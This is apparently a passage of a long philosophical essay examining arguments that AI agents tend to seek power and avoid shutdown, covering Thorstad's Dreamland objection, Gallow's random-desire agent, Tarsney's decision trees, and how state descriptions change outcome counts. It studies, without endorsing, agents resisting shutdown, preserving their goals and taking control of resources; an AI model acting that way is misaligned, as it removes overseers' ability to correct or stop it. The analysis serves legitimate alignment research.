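The philosopher David Thorstad also considers many similar states, but he introduces them by changing the agent's world. He takes the eight-state example of Turner and colleagues and replaces the single shutdown state with a network called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options in either room, so the 2021 theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it at every discount rate.

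Dreamland doesn't have to be very large. If the agent can also stay put in each state, three states are enough, one to match the right-hand entrance and two to match C and D. With uniform rewards and almost no discounting, entering Dreamland is then optimal with probability 0.49, compared with 0.32 for going right and 0.19 for going left. In the original example, the probability for shutdown was 0.24. If Dreamland has a hundred states, the probability that entering it is optimal rises to 0.97.

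Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive answers. The first is to accept that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. But an argument for existential risk needs a threat that engineers can't easily fix, and engineers could fix this one by teaching AI agents about Dreamland. The second is to say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states in Dreamland are and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he thinks it gives up the argument from counting states. If an agent treats a large network of states much as it would treat one shutdown state, then we can't conclude much from the fact that shutdown is one state.

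### Building more states and listing more states

Turner and colleagues could accept the result without contradicting themselves, because Dreamland is a different environment. An agent in Dreamland keeps running and making choices forever, unlike a machine that has been switched off. Dreamland is closer to a comfortable prison than to an off switch, so it is not surprising that adding it changes where agents go.

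It is less clear whether Dreamland would remove the danger. The model assumes that nothing gets out of Dreamland, but keeping a capable agent confined is a large part of the practical problem. Dreamland also needs far more resting places than the outside world. If it has N and the outside world has m, and rewards are independent, an agent enters with probability N/(N + m), so getting 99.9% of agents to enter takes 999 resting places inside for each one outside. Software can supply large numbers easily, since ten extra bits of memory multiply a program's possible states by 1,024. But an agent that stayed outside and got hold of enough hardware could run the same program and do other things as well. The outside options would then include a copy of Dreamland's, and the theorems would imply that agents tend to stay out. An agent that leaves for Dreamland also stops doing its job, which is a commercial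 problem.

A defender might add that a threat with an easy fix still shows how other threats could arise. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had already allowed for this reply, but he insisted that it needs a separate argument that draws on the theorems' mathematics. That seems right, since the theorems don't establish whether real environments are more like the original example or more like Dreamland.

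Splitting the shutdown state into a million look-alikes, by contrast, lengthens the list of states without changing the world. The two predictions in the Dreamland case can both be correct because they concern different worlds. After a split, they concern the same world under two descriptions, so someone who trusts the count under both must predict that the same agent will probably avoid shutdown and probably seek it. This makes the dilemma harsher than in the Dreamland case, because nobody can accept both results. The only reply left is that agents would value the look-alike states equally.

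That answer does not necessarily defeat the counting argument. If agents value the states of Dreamland equally, we can merge them, and the probabilities return to those of the original example. Thorstad is right that we could replace a single state with a network without changing behaviour, but only if the agent doesn't care where in the network it is. Turner and colleagues can say that C and D are different, because many goals would rank one above the other. They also don't need the agent to be perfectly indifferent among the sheep, because a weak and bounded interest in such details seldom outweighs the larger differences.

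The same test must also apply outside Dreamland. An agent that sees no difference between a thousand ways of counting sheep may see little difference between the two rooms. The test also gives different results for different goals. An agent that wants to make paperclips can make none in Dreamland, so for that agent the whole network is a single bad outcome, whereas an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might do so there as well as anywhere. Thorstad's example therefore doesn't refute the claim that most likely goals favour staying on, but it does show that the shape of the graph isn't enough to establish it.

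### Reshuffled values

Thorstad has another objection, which applies even if everyone agrees on the list of states. "Most reward functions" means most ways of assigning a given set of values to the states, but an agent acts on the values it has. He describes an agent that values shutdown at 3, the two inner states on the left at 2 each, the two on the right at 1 each, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one of the inner states on the right, the agent goes right instead.

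There are 1,680 ways to arrange those eight numbers. Judged by long-run average reward, shutdown is the best choice in 321 of them, a room is better in 1,210, and shutdown ties with a room in 149. Thorstad says that for this count to tell us anything about AI systems, the argument must be that the shutdown-seeking agent got its arrangement by luck. On that argument, slightly different training could easily have given it another arrangement, so if we train many such agents, many will resist shutdown.

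He doubts this, and compares it to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. With other parents and another upbringing he might have turned out differently, but it is implausible that he could easily have valued robbery at 1 and helping at −100. He could also blackmail her, which he values at −150, or murder her, which he values at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, 18 give a crime the highest value, but having the extra options hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime.

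The result in the old lady example also depends on how we list outcomes. If we group robbery, blackmail and murder as "harm her", there are two outcomes and half of the arrangements favour harm. If we list them separately, the share rises to three quarters, although nothing about the man has changed.

The example is persuasive because we know a good deal about how people acquire their values, but we know much less about how AI systems acquire theirs. Thorstad says that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning and training data to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. Someone who thinks that training shapes goals more haphazardly will disagree, and the theorems can't resolve this disagreement because their model doesn't include training.

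### The cube factory

Treating all reshufflings alike resembles the principle of indifference, an old rule for assigning probabilities. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz describes the principle as saying that propositions similar in a certain respect should get equal prior probability, and adds that the tricky part is explaining what counts as similar.

Bas van Fraassen's example of a cube factory shows the difficulty. The factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, so their faces have areas of up to 4 cm² and their volumes are up to 8 cm³. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm, and so a face area of at most 1 cm² and a volume of at most 1 cm³? The answer is 1/2 if we treat all lengths alike, 1/4 if we treat all areas alike, and 1/8 if we treat all volumes alike. *The Cube Factory Paradox* (Reiff 2025) traces the puzzle to van Fraassen's 1989 book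 *Laws and Symmetry*, and from there to a paradox that Joseph Bertrand published in 1888.

The simple count of outcomes has the same weakness. It also treats the listed possibilities equally, so a different list gives a different answer. In Turner's graph, the probability that going right is optimal fell from 3/4 to almost zero once the list included a million variants of the lower state.

Van Fraassen changes the scale, though, which does not affect this count. Suppose each state's reward is the cube of a uniform draw rather than the draw itself. The state with the highest draw still has the highest reward, so going right is still optimal with probability 3/4. POWER falls from 1/2 to 1/4 for shutdown and from 2/3 to 2/5 for C, but it is still higher for C. Splitting or merging states does change the count, and this has no counterpart in the cube factory, where every description covers exactly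 the same cubes.

Turner and colleagues' sense of "most" is even more robust. A critic of the cube factory can ask why lengths and not volumes should be uniform, but the matching question about rewards doesn't undermine a result that holds in every orbit. The list of states still matters, though, and predicting an actual agent's behavior from "at least half of the reshufflings" requires treating the reshufflings as roughly equally likely. This step applies the principle of indifference again, now to reward functions, and Thorstad's old lady example casts doubt on it.

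### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. The possible outcomes are "worlds," a finite list of the ways things could be for all she knows, and her desires assign a number to each. Gallow distinguishes two kinds of decision by how much a world includes. In a small-world decision, two different acts could lead to the same world, but in a grand-world decision they can't, because each world records at least which act Sia chose.

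In Gallow's example, Sia can pick any world for certain or take an act that might lead to any of them. If the worlds are small, no desires could make the uncertain act better than every certain one. If they are grand, she might prefer the uncertain act because she likes not knowing what will happen. Gallow uses grand worlds for most of his results. He says that an agent that wants to calculate π might rather not take time off to disempower humanity, and that the model shouldn't rule this out. He notes that Turner and colleagues assume small worlds.

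Gallow then draws Sia's desires at random. Each world has the same expected value, values above and below it are equally likely, and her desires for different worlds are independent. In any one-off decision, she is then as likely to prefer act A to act B as B to A, provided their expected consequences differ. If there are n acts and the worlds are grand, each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best. Both results hold for every finite list of worlds, so they still hold however the worlds are split.

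They hold up because they predict so little. Gallow does find three biases in Sia's choices. She tends to leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to choose acts that allow more choices later. Splitting a final outcome can change all three biases.

The first depends on a quantity called the magnitude of an act,

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if Sia does A. The magnitude is 1 if A leads to a single world for certain, and lower the more widely A spreads its probability. If desires for worlds are independent draws from one normal distribution, an act with a higher magnitude has a more variable expected utility, which makes it likelier to be the best act and also likelier to be the worst. Suppose there are three acts, each leading to one world for certain, so that each is best with probability 1/3. Now split the world after A into a million variants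 and let chance pick one. A's magnitude falls from 1 to 1/1,000 and its expected utility is almost exactly average, so A is best only when both of the others are below average. This has probability 1/4, the lowest that Gallow's bound allows. (Splitting the worlds after all three acts in the same way changes nothing.)

At full physical resolution, this bias leads to an absurd forecast. Sia can't predict the microscopic state that will follow an act, and one extra joule of heat at room temperature multiplies the number of possible microscopic states by about e to the power of 2.4 × 10²⁰. If she has an independent desire about each of them, the act that gives off the least heat has by far the highest magnitude. It is therefore the best act for about half of all random desires, whatever else it does and however many alternatives she has. The likely source of the error is the assumption that her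 desire for one microscopic state gives no information about her desire for a nearly identical one.

Gallow illustrates the preference for later choices with a game in which Sia can take a prize each day, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. For this example, he stipulates that worlds differ only in her choices and the prize she gets. With ten prizes, the probability that waiting on the first day is best is 9/10. If she could take the first prize in any of 100 colours, the probability would drop to 9/109, or about 8%. If chance chose the colour of the first prize instead, it would rise to about 99.8%. If the first prize came in only one colour and chance chose the colours of the other nine, it would be about 56%.

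Sia's tendency to keep her desires is partly more secure. In Gallow's example, she can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. If worlds record only whether she gets a or b, keeping her desires can't be worse, because it leaves both outcomes open. In the grand-world version, getting a with new desires is a separate outcome that she can't reach by keeping the old ones. If all three reachable worlds have identically distributed values, keeping her desires is best with probability 2/3, because it lets her reach two of the three. If she could choose among three versions of the change, each leading to a separate world, the probability would be 2/5.

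Gallow stresses that a bias towards more choices is not a bias towards survival. In another example, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which kills her one time in six but offers the same choice again if she lives. If Sia's desires are chosen at random, and she plans ahead and sticks to her plan, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. This result also depends on what counts as one outcome. The example treats everything Sia might do after taking the safe option as a single ending. If we listed the choices she would have in the rest of her life, the safe option would gain many outcomes.

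In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a commenter's example, where an early act offered more choices later but also left more to chance. He asked those who disliked his probability distribution over desires which one he should use instead. That is a fair question, and answering it requires some knowledge of Sia beyond the list of worlds.

### Tarsney's decision trees

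Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption that desires are independent. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one outcome from a fixed, finite list of at least three. It assigns utilities only to final outcomes, so the route matters only if the outcome records it. Its options at any point in the tree are a set of lotteries (probability distributions over the final outcomes), and it may also mix its strategies at random.

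A random agent, for Tarsney, has utilities from a distribution that meets three conditions. Exchanging the utilities of any outcomes leaves the distribution the same, no region of possible utilities has probability zero, and an agent that values every outcome equally has probability zero. He then compares positions in the tree by their sets of lotteries:

| How the larger set relates to the smaller | Random agent's choice |
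|---|---|
| Contains it and more | Larger set strictly more likely |
| Contains it in its interior | Larger set almost certain |
| Contains a relabelled copy of it | Larger set at least as likely |
| Contains a relabelled copy in its interior | Larger set strictly more likely |

A lottery is in the interior of the set of lotteries available to an agent if every lottery close to it is also available, so that the agent can shift a little probability from any outcome to any other.

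Many pairs of positions don't stand in any of these relations, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power would predict the choices of every random agent. In the proof, one position lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the rest equally likely, while another lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, an agent that values nine at 1 and one at 0 prefers to rule out the bad one, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that values one at 1 and nine at 0 prefers to make the good one more likely, for 1/4 instead of 1/9. Whether an agent is easy or hard to please also depends on how the outcomes are listed. If we list the one bad outcome as 91 variants, the agent that liked nine outcomes out of ten now likes only nine out of 100.

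Tarsney's symmetry condition allows utilities to be correlated, but it requires every pair of outcomes to be correlated to the same degree, so look-alikes can't be an exception. If two look-alikes were certain to have equal utility, every other pair would be too, and the agent would value everything the same, which Tarsney excludes. So a random agent on the coarse list is not a random agent on the finer one, unless we let it care about the differences between look-alikes as much as about any other differences.

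Suppose we split a final outcome into two variants, and a coin flip decides which one occurs, with the same odds whatever the agent does. Any set of lotteries that contained another still does, so the agent is still strictly more likely to choose the larger set. But the agent can't change the variants' relative odds, so no set has an interior any more. Tarsney's strongest result, that the agent almost certainly chooses the larger set, therefore no longer applies to any position in the tree. The agent may behave exactly as before, since it can still raise the probability of whichever coarse outcome it likes better on average.

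Splitting outcomes by the route taken weakens the argument more. Tarsney argues that survival gives an agent more power than destruction, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a survivor could have the same lottery by doing nothing. He admits that this is somewhat idealised. If the outcomes distinguish an idle machine from a destroyed one, the survivor can't have the destroyed agent's lottery, and an agent that values only the outcome in which it is destroyed prefers destruction. We can still compare survival and destruction by relabelling outcomes, provided the survivor has some lottery with the same pattern of probabilities, but this supports only the claim that survival is at least as likely to be chosen. If the agent could also choose among enough variants of its own destruction, relabelling would favour destruction, as it does in Turner's graph after the split.

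Tarsney expects his results to be most informative about agents that have a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. With ten outcomes whose utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, absolute power gives an expected utility of 10/11, or about 0.91, while no influence gives 1/2. If each outcome is split into a million equally likely variants and the agent can still choose only among the original ten, each choice is worth the average of a million draws, and the best has an expected utility of only about 0.5004. Tarsney notes that absolute power is arguably impossible "if outcomes are individuated finely enough", and argues that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. But this agent has nothing close to absolute power over the variants, even though it has absolute power over the original ten outcomes.

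## Proposed ways to single out one description of the world

If one list of outcomes were correct no matter who wrote it, nobody could arbitrarily split one state into a million nearly identical ones, and counts of reachable outcomes would have a firm basis. Physicists, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed ways to single out one description of the world, though mostly for purposes other than counting outcomes.

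A single example can test all of these proposals. An agent can stay in a room or take control of a factory. It then gives 20 commands, choosing each from ten alternatives that move it one step in different directions. Both places have dusty floors that nobody sweeps, so every sequence of commands leaves its own trail of footprints. In the factory, the first command also chooses which of ten products the machines will make from then on. If the agent stays in the room, the factory remains closed. Only the final situation has a reward.

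If we ignore footprints, staying leads to one outcome and taking control leads to ten, so under independent rewards control is optimal with probability 10/11. If each trail of footprints counts as a separate outcome, both choices lead to 10²⁰ outcomes and the probability is 1/2. We would need a privileged description to decide which probability to use.

### States that predict their own future

Physicists describe a gas by its macrostate, a set of molecular arrangements that have the same values of a few large-scale quantities such as pressure and temperature. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore argue that these sets are both facts about the gas and reflections of what we don't know about it.

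Shalizi and Moore's method starts with the quantities that somebody observes. It puts two histories of observations in the same state if they give the same probabilities for all later observations. For example, one position of a particle moving at constant speed isn't enough to predict its next position, but two successive positions are, because they give its velocity. The method therefore adds velocity to the description. The resulting groups, which Shalizi and Moore call causal states, form the coarsest grouping that keeps all the available information about future observations, and they satisfy the Markov condition.

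The systems that Shalizi and Moore discuss don't take commands. To apply the idea to an agent, we can treat two histories as the same state only if they give the same predictions for every later sequence of commands. Talvitie, Wolfe and Singh (2008), in *Building Incomplete but Accurate Models*, take a similar approach for agents that predict only certain features of what they observe. They look for the smallest refinement of those features that allows accurate predictions.

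In the factory example, the result depends on what the observer looks at:

| What someone observes | Final states after staying | Final states after taking control | Probability that control is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goods leaving the factory | 1 | 10 | 10/11 |
| The goods and the floors | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 1/2 |
| Only whether the agent is in the room | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first list omits footprints because they don't help predict which goods will leave the factory, while the second includes them because today's trail predicts tomorrow's very well.

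The choice of description also depends on how often the observer looks. Shalizi and Moore give the example of a litre of gas whose pressure and energy we measure once a year. By the next measurement the molecules have mixed so much that the old readings don't help predict the new ones, so all the readings fall into one causal state. Similarly, if cleaners swept both floors every night, the trails would be useful to an observer who looked every hour but not to one who looked once a day.

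Shalizi and Moore offer a measure for comparing observables, but it gives no reason to reject the floor and prefer the list without footprints. The measure is the share of the information in a state that bears on the future, and they say that a coarser description emerges from a finer one when its share is higher. For a cubic centimetre of argon, they calculate that the internal energy carries 33.3 bits of information, of which 28.9 bear on its value a millisecond later, a share of 0.87. For the exact arrangement of the molecules, the share is only about 0.5, even over a nanosecond. An undisturbed trail of footprints and the factory's product both have a share of 1, because the later state of each can be predicted perfectly from its present state.

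Dropping the observables altogether doesn't work either, because the coarsest description that predicts its own future puts the whole world into one state that never changes. Shalizi and Moore accept that the observer chooses what to predict, writing that "Nature has no preferred questions". Once that choice is made, the physics fixes the causal states.

### Merging states that make no difference to the reward

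Reinforcement learning researchers also want the coarsest adequate description, because programs plan faster with fewer states. In their case, the reward function usually decides what is adequate. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise a 2006 paper in which the same three researchers compared five criteria for merging states. From strictest to loosest, two states may be merged if they agree on:

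1. the immediate rewards and the probabilities of the next merged states;
2. the value of every action under every policy;
3. the value of every action under the best policy;
4. the best action and its value;
5. the best action alone.

An agent that plans with any of the first four still finds an optimal policy for the original problem, but an agent that plans with the fifth may not.

One of their examples is a small grid world in which each state records the agent's two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The third criterion drops the counter but keeps the colour, because the penalty for changing the colour is larger for some colours than for others. The fourth drops the colour as well, and the fifth also drops one of the coordinates. If the colour and the counter each have 100 possible values, each position has 10,000 states in the full model, 100 under the third criterion and one under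 the fourth. The world and the task are the same throughout, so even someone who knows the agent's goal has to choose among several lists of states.

The strictest criterion also has more than one version. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) treats "bisimulation" and "model irrelevance" as two names for the same criterion, but *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* distinguishes them and finds that bisimulation can merge more states.

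In the factory example, suppose that the first product is paperclips, the second is chairs, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the factory ends up making paperclips and 0 otherwise. If outcomes are distinguished only by final reward, there are two, "paperclips" and "no paperclips". The agent can reach both by taking control but only the second by staying, so taking control counts as having more options. An abstraction built for one goal may not work for another. If the agent were rewarded for chairs instead, the old list would still group chairs with a closed factory and eight other products under "no paperclips", so an agent using it couldn't tell success from failure.

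The outcome-counting argument needs a set of states that works for many goals, because nobody knows which goal the agent has. Under the first four criteria, no two fine states can be merged if the result must work for every reward function on the fine states. Take any two states s and s′, and the reward function that assigns 1 to s and 0 to every other state. Let m be the largest expected discounted number of visits to s that an agent starting there can achieve. This is at least 1, because the start counts as a visit. An agent that starts in s′ needs at least one step to reach s, so its optimal value is at most γm, which is less than m. The two states have different optimal values, so we can't merge them.

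The fifth criterion does allow some merging, but with absurd results. No action makes any difference after the last command, so all actions are equally good in every final situation. The criterion would so let us merge the closed factory with all ten products, and an agent that wanted paperclips would see no reason to take control.

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports a similar result for models used for planning. As a model must handle more policies and value functions, fewer models are good enough, until only an exact description of the environment remains. The agent in the factory example would then have to keep every trail, so control would no longer count as more options.

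Someone has to choose a class of reward functions larger than a single function but smaller than the set of all of them. Walsh and colleagues describe an algorithm that samples tasks from a distribution, finds which features of the state matter in each, and keeps every feature that matters in at least one. If all the sampled tasks are about the factory's products, the algorithm drops the footprints, leaving ten options after taking control and one after staying. A single task that rewards the agent for its last step being to the left would bring footprints back. If the whole trail is one feature, there are again 10²⁰ outcomes on each side. If each step is a separate feature, only the last one returns, so there are 100 outcomes after taking control and ten after staying, and the probability is again 10/11. Walsh and colleagues warn that the algorithm can also miss a feature that matters only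 in rare tasks.

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies merging states that are nearly alike, because exact criteria merge nothing in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. This is sensible for saving computation, but a tolerance doesn't determine a unique list of states. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1/20 for each step to the left. The rewards of two trails that differ in one step then differ by at most 1/20, which we might decide to ignore. But 20 such changes can turn a trail with no left steps into one with 20 left steps, and the rewards of those two differ by the full 1. If we merge every pair of trails that differ in one step, all the trails become one state. If we don't, we have to decide where to divide them.

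### Influence at a distance

In a review of Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a criterion that starts from how the parts of the world affect one another, without mentioning observers or rewards. He thought the post's notion of power was basically right, but objected that an MDP treats the whole world as one object with no parts, so it can't explain why agents would compete for particular things, such as money or energy. He preferred a network of variables, in which each variable depends directly on only some of the others and the agent decides the values of a few.

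Wentworth's example is a real-time strategy game. Players create and destroy many units and buildings, but over a long game the lasting effects come mainly from how many resources each player has. Anyone who wants to influence the late game must therefore control those few numbers. More generally, he wrote, an agent can affect many variables nearby, but only a handful of them, or some summary of them, matters to anything far away, so agents with different distant goals will compete for the same handful. Wentworth also hoped that these variables could serve as the yardstick that coherence theorems usually assume, a resource (often called money) that every agent can always use more of.

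In the factory example, suppose people in a distant town buy the goods. The method takes the network of causes and a boundary between near and far, and returns a variable with 11 values, one for each product and one for a closed factory. The trail has no effect on what people in the town can buy. So for any goal that concerns the town's goods, control counts as ten options against one.

Turner agreed with the review. He saw POWER as the right starting point, but as a black box that needs an account of which features of an environment produce convergence. He compared his results to the Sylow theorems in algebra, which derive facts about the internal structure of a group from its size. His theorems derive conclusions about power-seeking from certain facts about the state graph, but don't help anyone who lacks those facts. Wentworth had written elsewhere that an agent with no goals about nearby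 things cares only about controlling their summary. Turner corrected this by adding "if it cares at all", since an agent that values everything equally doesn't care about the summary either. He also proposed asking which goals make an agent care about which summaries.

That question matters because a few variables can have a great many values. Suppose the room has a letter slot, and the agent can send the town a 20-digit number. Staying then gives the agent 10²⁰ different effects on the town, while the factory gives it ten. If each distant effect counts as one outcome, control of the factory is almost never optimal. We would have to argue that people in the town care more about goods than about digits, or that agents do. (If the factory has a letter slot too, control is ahead again, by ten to one.)

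The claim about summaries is also false at full physical resolution. Moving dust changes the paths of distant molecules, so the exact state of the air in the town depends on the trail. A handful of variables is enough only if we describe the town coarsely or are too uncertain about everything else to use the remaining influence. Wentworth could reasonably reply that no agent can use molecular chaos to steer outcomes, so only the influence an agent can predict matters. But the criterion would then depend on what agents can predict, although it was supposed to describe the world without reference to them.

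Wentworth's later work makes the idea of a summary precise. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things but may explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob has chosen, provided that his variable also explains everything the two observables have in common. Her variable must meet two conditions:

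- **Mediation:** once we know the variable, each observable gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out the variable from either observable alone.

They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in a distant one.

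These conditions are sufficient because Bob's variable must capture everything the two observables share. Alice's variable can be read off either observable alone, so it is part of what they share, and Bob's variable determines it. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use either observable as his explanation, so Alice's variable must be a function of each one alone. Two natural latents for the same pair of observables are therefore the same variable, up to relabeling of its values. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions of these results for conditions that hold only approximately.

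This is the strongest uniqueness result among the proposals here. Suppose the observables are the stock in two shops in the distant town. Either shop's shelves reveal what the factory makes, and once we know that, the remaining differences between the shops are unrelated. The product is then a natural latent with 11 values, and control counts as more options. Now suppose the observables are two photographs of the dusty floor, one taken in the morning and one in the evening. Either photograph reveals the trail, and once we know that, the remaining differences between the photographs are unrelated, so the trail is a natural latent too. Wentworth and Lorell give a general example. If part of a system's state stays the same over a long period while the rest gets thoroughly mixed, the unchanging part is approximately a natural latent between the beginning and the end.

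The theorem assumes, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, that the agents already agree on how to divide the world into observables. The division matters even for simple data, such as rolls of a biased die. One roll gives little information about the bias, but each half of 1,000 rolls gives a good estimate, so the bias is approximately a natural latent between the two halves but not between single rolls.

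A natural latent may also not exist. Suppose two neighbours each report whether the factory is open. Each says "open" half the time, and they agree nine times out of ten. All four combinations of reports occur, so the only variable that can be worked out with certainty from either report alone is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the neighbours usually agree. If we use the first neighbour's report as the hidden variable, someone who has heard only the second report still lacks 0.47 of the one bit in the first.

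### Coarse-graining in physics

Statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of large systems by the motions of their particles, and it depends on discarding detail. Critics of this practice raise an objection similar to the one against outcome counting, that the results depend on how someone has chosen to group states.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes accepted much of this. He held that entropy measures how little we know about the molecules, and that macrostates depend on which quantities experimenters choose to observe or control. In the factory example, an experimenter who controls only the machines would count 11 outcomes, while one who also controls every footstep would count 2 × 10²⁰. Treating the agent as the experimenter gives something close to empowerment, which measures an agent's control over its own sensor readings.

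Shalizi and Moore think Jaynes's view is absurd because it seems to imply that an ice cube melts when someone becomes ignorant enough about it. A defender could answer that the melting is a fact and only the entropy assigned to it depends on the chosen variables. But this defence doesn't help outcome counting, because whether the agent goes to the factory is also a fact and can't depend on which experimenter counts the outcomes.

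In *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, Robertson (2018) defends coarse-graining without appealing to anyone's ignorance. In the framework she discusses, a physicist splits a probability distribution over all the microscopic states of a system into a relevant and an irrelevant part. For a gas, the relevant part might be the distribution of single particles, and the irrelevant part the correlations between them. The exact equation for the relevant part depends on the irrelevant part at the start and on the whole history since then. Both dependencies drop out if the irrelevant part is zero at the start and the influence of the past dies away much faster than the relevant part changes. The relevant part then obeys a law of its own, which Robertson calls autonomous.

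She argues that physicists are right to use a grouping when it yields an autonomous law. The limits of measurement are neither sufficient nor necessary to justify a grouping, because some groupings match what we can observe but yield no such law, and better microscopes are unlikely to change which groupings physicists choose. Her example of a description without an autonomous law is the centre of mass of everyone in Cambridge. We can calculate it at any time, but it isn't useful if we can only predict its movement by following every individual and averaging again. te Vrugt (2021) adds that the theory predicts very accurately how systems approach equilibrium, which suggests that these methods have some value despite the philosophical objections.

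Robertson's autonomy test gives a good reason to talk about the factory. Orders, stocks and machines determine tomorrow's output, wherever the dust lies, so the list of 11 outcomes passes, and on that list control counts as more options. But the trail of footprints also passes, since tomorrow's trail is today's trail plus any new steps. Any two descriptions that pass can be combined into a third, because if tomorrow's x depends only on today's x, and tomorrow's y only on today's y, then tomorrow's pair (x, y) depends only on today's pair. A description that includes both the factory and the footprints therefore passes too, and it gives 10²⁰ outcomes on each side. So does the complete microscopic state of an isolated system. The test excludes Cambridge's centre of mass, but it doesn't choose between the descriptions that pass.

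Whether detail can be ignored may also change. In the spin-echo experiment, the spins in a sample fall out of step until a radio pulse makes them realign and emit a signal. A coarse description leaves out the correlations that produce this signal. Robertson answers that we shouldn't expect coarse-graining to work in such cases, but that it usually does work. The same problem might arise with the factory. If a detective will follow the footprints and close the factory, part of the trail affects which goods leave it, and a description without footprints no longer has a law of its own.

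Robertson concedes that which regularities people find useful depends partly on their size and abilities. An agent small enough to handle individual molecules might not regard the second law of thermodynamics as an obvious regularity. This is harmless for her purposes, since it applies to every science, but it is a more serious problem for counting outcomes, because the agents in question may have abilities very different from ours. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, also stresses that autonomy comes in degrees, so using it to choose a list of descriptions requires a threshold.

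Grouping states as physicists do also doesn't justify giving each group the same weight. Statistical mechanics normally weights a group, called a macrostate, by how many microscopic states it contains. That rule would give almost all the weight here to the warmest final situation, because a little extra heat multiplies the number of microscopic states enormously. A running factory would probably get more weight than a closed one, but only because it is hotter.

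### Natural properties

Philosophers have asked the same question about properties in general. David Lewis argued in 1983 that a small set of properties is perfectly natural. Things that share them really resemble each other, and physicists aim to list them, with mass and charge as likely examples. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

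A simplicity prior gives more weight to goals with short descriptions, but description length depends on the language. A language whose basic words stand for perfectly natural properties would be a principled choice. Lewis also thought that naturalness should guide how we interpret people's desires. On his view, we should interpret someone as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case a life lasting an even number of weeks. Goals that depend on an arbitrary entry in an action log look similarly contrived.

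In the factory example, however, the perfectly natural properties give the exact position and charge of every particle. This is the finest list, and the two choices tie on it. Less natural properties don't obviously help, because it is hard to see why a factory would have a shorter definition than a footprint. A footprint is a dent in dust, but a definition of a factory would have to mention machines, products and probably owners. Lewis's theory may well exclude the strangest goals, but it gives no reason to prefer a description in terms of factories to one in terms of footprints.

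### Prediction and wanting

Even if one of these proposals singled out a list of states for prediction, that list might not be the right one for counting what agents want. Suppose the room contains a dial with a thousand positions that sets a lamp's brightness, and the agent can turn it only if it stays. The setting lasts, anyone can see it, and it predicts how bright the room will be tomorrow. It also follows a law of its own, and two photographs taken on different days both reveal it. Even without footprints, staying now leads to a thousand outcomes and taking control to ten, so under independent rewards control is optimal with a probability of only about 1%. Few people would conclude from this that most agents would prefer adjusting the lamp to taking control.

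One reply is that an agent with a factory could earn money and buy a lamp with a similar dial. Taking control would then lead to a relabelled copy of everything in the room, plus the products. This is a good reply and probably explains much of the convergence claim's appeal, but it depends on what money can buy, not on how we list the states.

Predictive states also include many things that matter only as means. To forecast how many paperclips a factory will make, we need to know how much steel it has, so seven tonnes and eight tonnes are different states. An agent that wants paperclips prefers eight tonnes only because it can make more paperclips from them. If each amount of steel gets its own independent reward, the model treats steel as something the agent values for its own sake. The MDP in Turner and colleagues' theorems uses the same states to determine what happens next and to define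 what the agent might want. With rewards built from features, as in Turner's 2022 version, steel can affect what happens next without directly affecting the reward.

A description that is ideal for prediction can also merge situations that someone cares about. Suppose the agent can arrange a concert, and a month later nothing we observe depends on whether it took place. The histories with and without the concert then belong to the same causal state, even though an agent that wanted the concert got what it wanted in only one of them. We could add the concert to the list of things observed from the beginning, but our reason would be that somebody wants it.

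Talvitie and colleagues' method suggests a better order, which is to start with the differences that the goals concern and then add whatever distinctions are needed to predict them. The added distinctions help the agent plan, but they don't get rewards of their own and shouldn't add to the count of outcomes. Because this order starts from a list of goals, prediction can't supply that list.

The best argument for using prediction to choose a description is that an agent builds its goals from concepts it forms in order to predict. Wentworth and Lorell point out that children learn a new word from a handful of examples, and that researchers can merge separately trained neural networks, both of which suggest that different minds divide up the world in similar ways. They expect systems with limited capacity to settle on natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that carry the information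 needed for prediction. If so, goals about exact arrangements of molecules would be rare, and theorists could exclude them without relying on their own taste.

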